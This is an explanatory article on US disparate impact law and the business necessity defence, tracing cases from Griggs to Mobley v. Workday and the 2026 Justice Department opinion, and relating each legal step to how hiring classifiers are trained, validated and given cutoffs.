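# Business necessity and disparate impact: the legal defence and how to build it into a classifier's training

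## Background: disparate impact claims and hiring classifiers

Disparate impact is a ground of liability in US employment law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and binds employers with fifteen or more employees. An employer can break the law by applying a neutral rule to every applicant, regardless of intent, if the rule selects members of one protected group at a substantially lower rate than others. The main defence is business necessity, which requires the employer to prove that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.

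The disparate impact doctrine developed in cases about diploma requirements and written tests. Many employers now screen applicants with a classifier, a program that scores applicants and sorts them by score. Computer scientists have tried to build the business necessity defence into a classifier's training by minimising the disparity between groups while keeping performance above a floor. Judging this attempt requires knowing what a plaintiff and an employer must each prove in court, and what training a classifier involves.

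### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power openly discriminated by race at its Dan River power plant in Draper, North Carolina. Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. In 1955, the company began requiring a high school diploma for new employees in every department except Labor. When it stopped restricting Black workers to Labor in 1965, it began requiring a diploma to transfer out of that department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests.

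From that September, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test of general intelligence and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed. Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees brought the case.

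The requirements were the same for everyone, but their effects were very uneven. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Both pairs of figures are in a footnote to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and neither pair comes from Dan River. The appeals judges had already agreed that white workers did far better on the company's requirements, so the Court did not need local pass rates.

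Those same appeals judges had ruled for the company because they saw no racial purpose in the diploma and test rules. Duke Power also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, which was some evidence of good will. The Supreme Court left the finding on intent alone, but all eight participating justices voted to reverse. In the opinion, which Open Casebook's *Disparate Impact* reprints, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation." The employer therefore had to show that each requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question."

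Duke Power could not show that its diploma and test requirements were related to good work at the plant, and had never studied whether they were. A vice president testified that the company adopted them because it judged that they would improve the overall quality of the workforce. The plant's records showed that white employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and earn promotions without a diploma. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the whole white workforce.

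Finally, the company argued that Title VII expressly allows "any professionally developed ability test" that an employer does not design, intend or use to discriminate. The Court agreed with the EEOC that this clause protects only job-related tests, so a test publisher's expertise could not replace evidence that the test was related to the job. An employer who buys a scoring model from a reputable vendor today seems to need the same kind of evidence.

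Burger limited the ruling. Employers could still use tests and did not have to prefer a less qualified applicant over a better qualified one. But a test had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

### Disparate treatment

Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected attribute. The plaintiff must prove a discriminatory motive, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. The plaintiff need only show that the protected attribute was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons. Business necessity is not a defence to disparate treatment, so an employer who rejects women on purpose cannot justify it by arguing that it helps the business.

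A lopsided workforce is not enough to show which kind of discrimination occurred, or whether any did. Joe's Stone Crab, a Miami Beach restaurant, hired 108 men and no women as food servers between 1986 and 1990. The trial judge cleared the restaurant of intentional discrimination but held it liable for disparate impact. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out that judgment because nobody had identified a neutral practice that caused the gap. The appeals judges thought some of the trial judge's findings pointed towards intentional discrimination, and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider that claim.

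### The three steps of a Title VII case

Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The rules are in 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), which the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* reproduces in full. A key word in them is "demonstrates", which Congress defined to mean that a party must both produce evidence and persuade the court. If the judge remains undecided on a point, the party that had to demonstrate it loses that point.

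The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the plaintiffs showed that white workers held most of the noncannery jobs and nonwhite workers most of the cannery jobs. The Supreme Court held that the makeup of the workforce was not enough and that plaintiffs had to isolate the practice responsible. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel stresses in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that Congress kept this requirement when it overrode another part of *Wards Cove* in 1991. Bains, a civil rights lawyer writing in January 2026 for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, says the right comparison is with people who were qualified and available for the job,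 rather than with the general population. Bains adds that courts typically look for a disparity that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Congress made one exception to the requirement that a plaintiff identify a particular employment practice. If the plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as a single practice. A classifier that combines dozens of facts into one score looks like a good candidate for that exception, though an employer could reply that an engineer can remove one input at a time and measure how the selection rates change.

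Once the plaintiff has proved the impact and its cause, the employer must persuade the judge that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Congress placed this burden on the employer in 1991, overriding *Wards Cove*. In that case, the Court had required the employer only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff then had to persuade the judge that the justification failed. Congress defined neither "job related" nor "business necessity", and lawyers disagree sharply about how much an employer must prove.

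An employer who proves business necessity can still lose if the plaintiff demonstrates an alternative practice with less disparate impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. Congress defined "alternative employment practice" by reference to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. That law included *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), quoted by Bains, which required the plaintiff to show that another selection device, without a similarly undesirable racial effect, "would also serve the employer's legitimate interest." When the Office of Legal Counsel restates this step, it inserts "equally effective" in square brackets, though those words are not in the statute. The addition matters because an alternative that predicts performance very slightly worse than the employer's model might serve the employer's legitimate interest and yet fail a strict test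 of equal effectiveness.

Title VII allows the EEOC, the Attorney General and private individuals to sue, but the federal government has mostly withdrawn from disparate impact cases since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), the EEOC told staff in an internal memo to close nearly all pending worker charges based solely on unintentional discrimination and to send the workers letters giving them 90 days to sue. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, reasoning that they press employers to make decisions based on race. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw guidelines that employers have relied on for decades, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact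 Guidance*.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The same month, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the software company Workday over AI hiring tools, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for a résumé-scoring machine is the same one the Civil Rights Act has always raised about screening devices, namely whether it measures what the job requires.

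### What a hiring classifier is

Duke Power's rule was a crude classifier that turned two facts about a person, a diploma and a test result, into a yes or no. A modern hiring classifier makes the same kind of decision with a formula that a computer has fitted to data.

The builder starts with records of past applicants or employees. Each record contains features, which are facts the model may use, such as years of experience or a certificate, and a label, which is the outcome the model should predict. Here $x_i$ denotes the features of person $i$, and $y_i$ denotes the label, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The record may also include the person's protected attribute, $z_i$, whether or not the builder lets the model use it.

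Labels usually come from past hiring decisions or from job ratings, and the choice matters a great deal for the legal defence. Past decisions are plentiful, but a model that matches them perfectly has only reproduced the recruiters' judgement. Duke Power lost because it could offer only its own judgement. Supervisors' ratings are more closely tied to the job, but they exist only for people the employer hired, and they will reflect any prejudice the supervisors have. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), from the Justice Department, the EEOC and other agencies, listed historical bias and unrepresentative data among the sources of discrimination in automated systems.

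From the features the model computes a score. In the simplest common design, logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum,

$$s_i = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \theta_k x_{ik},$$

where $x_{i1}$ to $x_{ik}$ are the person's features and the numbers $\theta$ are weights. A fixed formula, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, converts the score into an estimated probability of a good outcome. Larger models compute the score in more complicated ways. The employer then picks a cutoff and selects everyone whose score reaches it. The cutoff is a separate decision from the weights, and often it depends on nothing more than the number of places to fill.

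Training is the search for good weights, and it needs a measure of how bad a given set of weights is. That measure is the loss. Logistic regression uses

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of records. Take an employee with a good label. If the model gave that person a probability of 0.9, the term in the sum is about 0.1. If it gave 0.1, the term is about 2.3, more than twenty times as large. The computer adjusts the weights again and again in whatever direction lowers the average, and stops when it can gain little more.

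The protected attribute $z$ does not appear in that formula, so ordinary training does not account for disparity. The formula also takes the labels as given. A low loss means the model predicts the labels well, which is evidence of job relatedness only as far as the labels measure job performance.

### How a model without race or sex as an input can still select unequally

Suppose a warehouse gets applications from 100 men and 100 women, and scores them with a model that has two yes-or-no features: a forklift certificate and an unbroken work history over the past five years. Sex is not an input. Sixty men and sixty women hold the certificate. Eighty men but only fifty women have an unbroken history, because more women took time out to raise children. Within each sex, the certificate is equally common among people with and without a break.

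In the old data, people with both features tended to have the better labels. The trained model gives two points for the certificate and one for the unbroken history, and the employer sets the cutoff at three, so an applicant needs both. Of the sixty men with certificates, 48 (80%) have an unbroken history, compared with 30 (50%) of the sixty women with certificates. The selection rates are 48% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.625, well below the four-fifths that the federal guidelines use as a rule of thumb.

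Leaving sex out of the inputs did not prevent this, because work history differs between men and women and the model gives it weight. Bains describes the general danger as an algorithm that overweights unnecessary factors that correlate with identity. Whether work history is unnecessary depends on what the warehouse work requires, which the selection rates cannot show.

The cutoff also affects the disparity. With a cutoff of two points, the certificate alone is enough to pass, so 60 men and 60 women pass and the disparity disappears without any change to the weights. But the employer then has 120 successful applicants and may have had room for only 78.

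### From the legal steps to the builder's tasks

In court, the plaintiff has the burden of proof on the first and third steps, and the employer has it on the second. A builder who wants a model that can be defended in a lawsuit has to work through all three in advance.

The builder first needs to measure the disparity by comparing each group's selection rate at the cutoff the employer will use. Someone must therefore hold data on race and sex, even if the model does not use them. In the warehouse, this means comparing 48 with 30.

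The employer must then justify the disparity with evidence that people with unbroken work histories do the warehouse job better, the kind of evidence Duke Power never gathered. In the mathematical version of the defence, the performance floor replaces this step. It sets how well the model must predict before the employer will accept it, and is only as reliable as the labels used to measure those predictions.

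The builder still has to look for a better model. The builder could replace work history with a short trial of order picking, then check whether the new model fills the 78 places about as well while passing more women. If it does and the employer refuses to use it, a plaintiff who learns of the model may have a case at the third step.

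## What the business necessity defence permits

Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so judges have decided case by case what an employer must prove, and they have not all adopted the same standard. An employer could therefore successfully defend a scoring model in one court and lose in another on the same evidence.

### From Albemarle to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Unlike Duke Power, Albemarle Paper studied whether its tests predicted good work, but it did so badly. The company ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where applicants for skilled lines of work needed a diploma and passing scores on two tests, the Beta and the Wonderlic. Black employees sued, and a few months before the trial the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that plant officials then ran on their own. Supervisors compared current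 workers two at a time and picked the better of each pair, and the study measured the correlation between their picks and the workers' test scores.

The Supreme Court rejected the study in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Scores on the Beta correlated significantly with the supervisors' picks in only three of eight lines of work. The company had asked supervisors only who did the better job, so nobody could tell what criteria they used. They mostly compared people in jobs near the top of each line, though new workers started at the bottom. The workers they compared were also experienced and white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and Black. The Court drew on the EEOC's guidelines of the time and required an employer to show by professionally acceptable methods that a test predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of the job.

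A classifier trained on supervisors' ratings can easily repeat these mistakes. The ratings can be as vague as the picks at Albemarle, and the people rated may differ a good deal from applicants.

*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Based on national figures, the two rules together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state argued that height and weight are related to the strength guards need, but it offered no evidence of the link. The Court answered that the state could test applicants' strength directly. In a footnote, it added that a practice with a disparate impact must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance." Like height in this case, most features in a hiring model stand in for a quality that the employer could, at least in principle, measure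 directly.

Two years later, the Court was much more lenient toward the New York City Transit Authority, which refused to employ anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Court accepted that the rule was job related because it significantly served safety and efficiency, even in jobs where those goals did not require it.

*Wards Cove* (1989) made that looser approach the general test. Judges were to ask whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". A flimsy justification would fail, but the employer did not have to show that the practice was essential.

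Congress moved the burden of persuasion back to the employer in 1991, but it was less clear about the standard. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a 1990 bill that defined business necessity, saying it would push employers into quotas. In the compromise that followed, Congress said it meant to codify the concepts of business necessity and job relatedness from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Those decisions are inconsistent, so lawyers can cite *Dothard* for a strict standard or *Beazer* for a lenient one.

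### How much an employer must prove

The strictest reading of the defence comes from *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), decided by the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs public transport around Philadelphia, required applicants to its transit police to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes. About 12% of women passed, compared with almost 60% of men. The trial judge upheld the test, largely because fitter officers do better police work. The appeals court sent the case back, reasoning that Congress had rejected *Wards Cove* and that "more is better" could not justify a pass mark. A pass mark with a disparate impact had to measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question." Serving officers had failed SEPTA's fitness tests and kept their jobs, which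 suggested that the pass mark was higher than the job required.

The strict reading is demanding, but an employer with good evidence can meet it, as SEPTA did when it won the second appeal in 2002. The court accepted a study of how well people performed a set of policing tasks. Those who had passed the run succeeded at 70% to 90% of the job standards, while those who had failed it succeeded at 5% to 20%.

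Five years later the same court faced a rule for which "minimum qualifications" made little sense, because a clean criminal record is not a skill. Douglas El was training to drive disabled passengers for a SEPTA contractor and lost the job because of a murder conviction from 40 years earlier, when he was fifteen. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), the court asked whether the policy accurately distinguished applicants who posed an unacceptable level of risk from those who did not. It required some empirical proof and would not accept common sense alone. SEPTA had expert reports on reoffending and El offered no expert in reply, so SEPTA won without a trial. The judges expressed doubts about the policy and said that expert evidence that the risk falls to an ordinary level after enough years might have changed the result.

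The lenient reading requires only that a practice be a reasonable way to serve a valid interest. It draws on *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case in which the Supreme Court said defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interest behind their policies. The Court called this step analogous to business necessity under Title VII. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now wants the reading applied in full to employers.

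The warehouse in the earlier example uses a model that rejects applicants who have a forklift certificate but a break in their work history. Suppose the warehouse looks back at 1,000 certified workers it hired before it used the model, half of whom had an unbroken history. After six months, 90% of those with an unbroken history were meeting the picking target, compared with 84% of the others.

Under the lenient reading, the warehouse wins easily. It might not need the study, since steady work is plausibly related to reliability. Under *Lanning* it should lose, because 84% of the people it now turns away can do the job. Under *El* the warehouse would first have to name the harm a bad hire could cause. A missed picking target is hardly an unacceptable risk. A forklift accident would be one, but the builder would then need accident records as labels, because a model trained on picking targets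 would prove nothing about accidents.

A model's average loss does not settle the strict question, because it covers everyone in the data, while the *Lanning* standard depends on how people just below the cutoff would perform. If eight in ten of them would succeed, the cutoff is too high, however accurate the model is overall. *Lanning* also concerned a pass mark, whereas many employers use a model to rank applicants for a fixed number of places. An employer with 78 places and 120 capable applicants has to choose among them. To do so by score, it needs evidence that higher scores go with better work all the way up the ranking, which is different from proving that a cutoff marks the minimum ability the job requires.

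### Validation under the Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted together in 1978, describe in detail what evidence of job relatedness should look like. Under them, a selection procedure with a disparate impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it in one of three ways.

Criterion-related validation is the closest to what a builder already does. The employer shows with data that scores predict some measure of work behaviour, called the criterion, or correlate significantly with it. The usual statistic is the correlation coefficient,

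$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $s_i$ is person $i$'s score, $y_i$ is that person's result on the criterion, and the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The study can be predictive, testing applicants and measuring their work later, or concurrent, testing people who already have the job, as Albemarle did.

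The Guidelines generally treat a procedure as related to the criterion when a correlation that large would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty. This standard was sensible for studies of a hundred workers, where $r$ has to reach about 0.2, but it is very low for a company with 10,000 records, where 0.02 is enough. In the warehouse, the correlation between an unbroken history and meeting the target is only about 0.09, yet with 1,000 workers it easily meets the standard. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they expect an employer to weigh how useful the procedure is against how much disparity it causes. A builder who reports only that the result is statistically significant has left out this comparison, which is the harder part of the argument.

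Content validation suits tests that sample the job itself. The employer shows that the content of the procedure represents important parts of the work, as a typing test does for a typist. A short trial of order picking could qualify at the warehouse. A score computed from a résumé almost never could, because the applicant does none of the work as part of the assessment. The Guidelines also rule out relying mainly on content validation for tests of intelligence, personality and other traits that an employer has to infer.

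Construct validation is for those traits. The employer must show that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as conscientiousness, and that the characteristic matters for success in the job. A vendor that claims its model can detect "grit" from a video interview would have to prove both points, and proving the second normally requires criterion-related evidence.

So most hiring classifiers will depend on criterion-related validation. Testing a trained model on records held out of training supplies the statistics for this validation, but it does not show that the criterion is a fair measure of the work or justify the cutoff. Under the Guidelines, the cutoff should normally match ordinary expectations of acceptable proficiency in the workforce, which is close to what the court in *Lanning* later required.

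### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that nearly all of this is wrong. The Office says an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It treats background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job related, and says that only an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job can lead to liability.

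The Office of Legal Counsel argues that, under the Constitution, the government may not push private employers into racial discrimination that it could not practise itself. If employers can lose a lawsuit over unequal results alone, the argument goes, they will watch the racial balance of their hiring and adjust it. The Office therefore reads Title VII as a way of exposing hidden intent to discriminate. A disparity is suspicious if the employer has no good reason for the practice that causes it, but a plausible reason removes most of the suspicion, so the defence has to be easy to satisfy. On this view, the word "necessity" does not require a stricter test, because lawyers have long used "necessary" to mean useful or convenient, as Chief Justice John Marshall did in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819).

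The Office of Legal Counsel also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Under *Callais*, a voting map with unequal results leads to liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

The opinion is equally critical of the validation rules. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and notes that employers turn to long technical manuals to understand them. An employer must also work out which part of its hiring process caused the disparity, though Congress gave that task to the plaintiff. Officially, an employer has to validate only procedures with a disparate impact, but it often won't know whether a procedure has one until it studies the racial effects of its hiring, and the Office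 of Legal Counsel objects to such studies too. The Office concludes that the validation rules are unlawful.

The complaint about paperwork has some force, because a small employer could easily have a sound test and incomplete records. The reading of business necessity is harder to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to persuade the judge that a practice is job related. If a judge must presume that a test is job related, the plaintiff has to persuade the judge that it isn't, which is roughly the arrangement in *Wards Cove* that Congress overrode.

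The opinion also fits poorly with the precedents. Its list of presumptively job-related practices includes aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, which Duke Power could not justify in *Griggs*. Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at a plant that had segregated its jobs by race. That is a fair account of the history, but the Court did not give it as its reason. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), a unanimous Court again treated disparate impact as a claim that does not require proof of intent.

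*Albemarle* is no easier to explain away, because the company had a rational purpose, ordinary commercial tests and even a study. Civil rights lawyers rely on this line of cases. A résumé-scoring machine could fail Burrows's test because it doesn't measure what the job requires, even if its owner had a rational purpose in buying it.

Even so, courts could adopt the lenient reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Title VII's disparate impact rules are constitutional, though Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that it would one day have to. *Callais* suggests that the present justices might read the statute narrowly to avoid striking it down.

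Even the lenient reading limits which classifiers an employer can defend. If a model scores applicants higher for a first name because many past hires shared it, the employer would struggle to name any plausible connection with the job. Complex models pick up patterns like this when nobody checks for them, and an employer that doesn't know which traits raise an applicant's score will find it hard to show that the model is rational.

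The opinion does not bind judges. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note to employers, describes it as binding only the EEOC, which asked for it. But federal agencies customarily follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations to conform to this one. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July, that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, and that the practical effect on private employers is limited.

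Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that lawyers will use the Justice Department's arguments in future challenges to disparate impact liability. Judges will have to weigh those arguments for themselves, because under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) a court may not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because the reading is reasonable. The same rule weakens the Uniform Guidelines, which courts once treated with great respect.

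### Federal enforcement in December 2026

The Justice Department tied its opinion to President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, according to Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026). The EEOC still sues employers on other grounds. Littler, an employment law firm, counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, similar to the year before.

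On 28 October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. The guidance, which built on *El*, discouraged blanket bans and advised employers to consider the seriousness of the offence, the time since, and the nature of the job. The commission added that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance. *El* itself still binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so a model that takes criminal records as an input carries much the same risk in a private lawsuit there as before the vote.

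The EEOC is withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines but does not appear to have finished. Its regulatory agenda, published around the start of July, listed a final rule to rescind them and a separate proposal to drop the related record-keeping duties, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Seyfarth, another employment law firm, noted that existing requirements stay in effect in the meantime. Law360 reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review by late October. There was still no sign of a published final rule in early December.

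On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department declared the Guidelines unconstitutional, another part of the government renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping rules until 30 June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to keep collecting data on applicants' race and sex.

If the EEOC withdrew the Guidelines, the most detailed public standard for validation would be gone, but *Albemarle*, in which the Court demanded professionally acceptable methods, would remain precedent. Industrial psychologists have their own published standards for validating tests, and expert witnesses would presumably rely on those. A builder who stopped validating because of the withdrawal would have little to show a judge in a private suit.

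### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched private suit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, the vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024) allowed the disparate impact claims in the second complaint to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

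The case has since grown to four plaintiffs and several statutes, and the claims have reached different stages.

| Claim | Law | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Race (Black applicants) | Title VII | Going ahead since July 2024; no decision on a class action as of February 2026 |
| Sex | Title VII | Plaintiffs sought to add it in November 2025; part of the case in June 2026 |
| Age (40 and over) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Going ahead as a nationwide collective action; judge refused an immediate appeal in July 2026 |
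| Disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Going ahead; a second plaintiff's revised claim survived in June 2026 |
| Race, sex and age | California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Survived a motion to dismiss in June 2026 |
| Race (Asian American applicants) | Title VII | Dismissed in June 2026 on procedural grounds |
| Intentional discrimination | Federal law | Dismissed in July 2024 |

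The age claim has moved furthest. In 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to represent other applicants over 40. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she did so because both sides could use common evidence to argue whether the system has a disparate impact, even though employers give its recommendations different weight. The group could include hundreds of millions of people. On 2 December 2025 the court approved a plan for notifying them, according to a case summary by Charap and Houri (2023, since updated).

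Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts agree, as HR Dive notes, but Judge Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's running case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Title VII claims are less advanced. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* described Mobley's request for class certification as still pending in February.

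Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports a disability claim based on the theory that software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. The warehouse's work-history feature captures the same gaps, so it could expose the employer to claims from people who took time off for cancer treatment as well as from women who took time out to raise children. Workday denies the allegations. It says its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

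The plaintiffs may not get to see those tests, because the court ruled on 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, Law360 reports. But a party generally cannot use some privileged material to prove its case while withholding the rest of it from the other side. A builder who expects to need the testing as a defence should therefore decide early which work is legal advice and which is ordinary engineering.

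The judge has so far ruled mainly on who may sue whom and under which statute, and has not decided whether Workday's tools are job related or consistent with business necessity. If the case goes to trial, it could become the first major test of how much validation a machine-learned score needs.

### State law

The federal retreat has not changed state law, and employers in California may face a stricter standard than the federal one. The state's employment regulations require the employer to prove an overriding legitimate business purpose. The practice must be necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business and must effectively achieve that purpose. This standard is much closer to *Dothard* than to "rational, convenient, or helpful". California also adopted the Uniform Guidelines into its regulations long ago, so withdrawing the federal version would not by itself remove them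 from state law.

Since 1 October 2025, further California rules have specifically covered automated decision systems, meaning any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The warehouse's simple points model would count. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. The rules do not strictly require testing, but a plaintiff can use the lack of it as evidence.

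The same rules can treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Workday objected to the California claims against it because many of the applicants and jobs were outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Judge Lin's order of 22 June 2026 let those claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. A California company that sells a scoring model nationwide may have to meet California's standard everywhere.

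Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools. New York City requires an annual bias audit of many such tools and publication of the resulting impact ratios. It does not set a minimum ratio or require evidence that a tool predicts good work, so an employer could comply with the city's audit law and still have no business necessity defence.

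The federal government may challenge some of these laws. Executive Order 14281 told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. It would be difficult to argue that Title VII does, because Congress preserved state employment discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A challenger would probably have to persuade a court that a state's disparate impact rule compels employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar argument about the EEOC's guidelines.

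## Whether the employer must use the least discriminatory option

An employer that proves business necessity has justified some disparity, but a builder also needs to know whether the law requires the employer to make that disparity as small as possible. Some computer scientists assume that it does. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wrote that an employer relying on business necessity must still ensure the "least possible" disparate impact that its performance constraints allow. They designed a training method to do this by minimising a measure of disparity while keeping the loss under a ceiling. If they were wrong about the law, the method may still be a good one, but an employer couldn't claim to have met a legal standard by using it and wouldn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

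### Where the "least possible" claim comes from

Zafar and colleagues make the claim twice, both times citing a law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) by Barocas and Selbst. The article is an odd source for a strict duty, because its abstract complains that the law requires too little. A practice can count as a business necessity when it predicts future employment outcomes, and data mining is meant to find predictive correlations. Unless someone can show that the correlations are spurious, Barocas and Selbst write, Title VII "would appear to bless" the result, even where the correlations reflect past prejudice.

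At the third step of a Title VII case, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and the employer is liable only if it "refuses to adopt" that alternative. The claim that employers must use the least discriminatory option most likely comes from this step, but the duty not to refuse a proven alternative is much weaker than a duty to find the best one. Suppose three models predict equally well and have impact ratios of 0.63, 0.75 and 0.85. If the employer uses the first and a plaintiff proves that the second is available, the employer can comply by switching to the second, even though the third is less discriminatory.

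The wording closest to "least possible" is in the Uniform Guidelines, quoted in King and Wang's *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*. Under the Guidelines, an employer carrying out a validity study should investigate alternatives that have "as little adverse impact as possible", and if two procedures are substantially equally valid, it should use the one with less impact. Even so, an employer that has made a reasonable effort to learn of alternatives, and has validated its own procedure, may keep using it.

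Two months before the agencies published the Guidelines, the Supreme Court rejected a similar requirement in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978). A lower court had wanted a builder to use the hiring method that would let it consider the most minority applicants, but Justice William Rehnquist found no support for that requirement in the purpose of Title VII. *Furnco* concerned disparate treatment, so it doesn't settle the matter for disparate impact, and King and Wang found no case that reconciles it with the Guidelines. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), a federal trial judge in Wisconsin did treat investigating alternatives as an obligation, and decided that the city's fire department had met it.

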